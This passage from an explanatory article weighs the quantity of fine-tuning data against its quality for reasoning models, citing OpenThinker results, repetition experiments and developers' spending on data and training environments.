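| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 12.7% | 31.8% |
| OpenThinker | 114,000 | 25.3% | 44.1% |
| OpenThinker2 | 1 million | 38.7% | 47.0% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.2 million | 53.3% | 53.7% |

The last step added only a fifth more examples, so most of that improvement probably came from a better recipe. The choice of questions had a large effect. Models trained on 31,600 examples from the best single source of programming questions scored 17 points higher on average than models trained on the same number from the worst. Drawing questions from the best two sources also worked better than mixing 16.

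Filtering out doubtful answers didn't help. A grader judged only 53.6% of the s1 answers correct, but the set still worked well. For this kind of training, quality seems to depend more on hard questions and useful demonstrations of reasoning than on correct final answers.

The 1.2 million examples are also much less varied than 1.2 million different questions would be. Guha and colleagues collected 16 answers to each question, which implies about 75,000 questions.

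*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of examples, the number of passes and the quality of the teacher. With the total number of training updates fixed, 128 passes over 400 examples beat one pass over 51,200 by 12 to 26 points. This is weaker evidence for small sets than it appears, because much of the advantage came from learning to finish answers. Unfinished answers score nothing, and models trained for one pass finished only 24% of their answers before running out of space, compared with 89% after 32 passes.

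More examples did help when the number of passes stayed the same and the teacher was good. The table shows average accuracy on three tests after 16 passes:

| Examples | Teacher with 0.6 billion parameters | Teacher with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20.6% | 26.1% |
| 1,600 | 20.8% | 35.5% |

Quadrupling the examples added 9 points with the stronger teacher and almost nothing with the weaker one. Adding data therefore helped more when the data was good. A team that tests only poor data could wrongly conclude that quantity doesn't matter.

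*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (2026) explains why larger sets can do harm. In its mathematical model, more examples strengthen skills that pretraining neglected but interfere with skills already learned, so the set has a best size. The LIMO comparison may show this interference, but OpenThinker3 suggests that for a wide range of reasoning tasks, the best size can be far above a thousand examples.

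The size of the starting model may also explain some of the disagreement. LIMO and s1 used a 32-billion-parameter model, while OpenThoughts and Kopiczko's team trained much smaller ones. According to *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), earlier work by Zhang and others found that fine-tuning loss falls much faster with model size than with the number of examples. A small model may need many examples to learn what a larger one can already do.

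### What developers buy

AI developers act as if they need far more than a thousand examples. Kopiczko and colleagues note that modern post-training uses millions of worked examples. Developers also pay for expert-written problems and for reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice software in which a program checks a model's attempts.

One researcher attributed $1 billion a year to each data seller. If an expert-written problem cost $1,000, or about seven hours of work at $150 an hour, that would buy a million problems. Buying that many at that price makes sense only if both quality and quantity matter. Developers also need examples for many different jobs, and a thousand examples for each of a thousand tasks would add up to a million.

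The s1 model came close to Gemini's AIME score by training on Gemini's answers, but the company with the best model has no better model to learn from and has to rely on experts or checkers. An environment can be especially valuable because its checker can grade millions of attempts at the same task, as in the experiment with the wind problem. Spending on environments is therefore partly a way to turn more compute into training data, and we can't tell from that spending how much of the benefit comes from better tasks and how much from more attempts.
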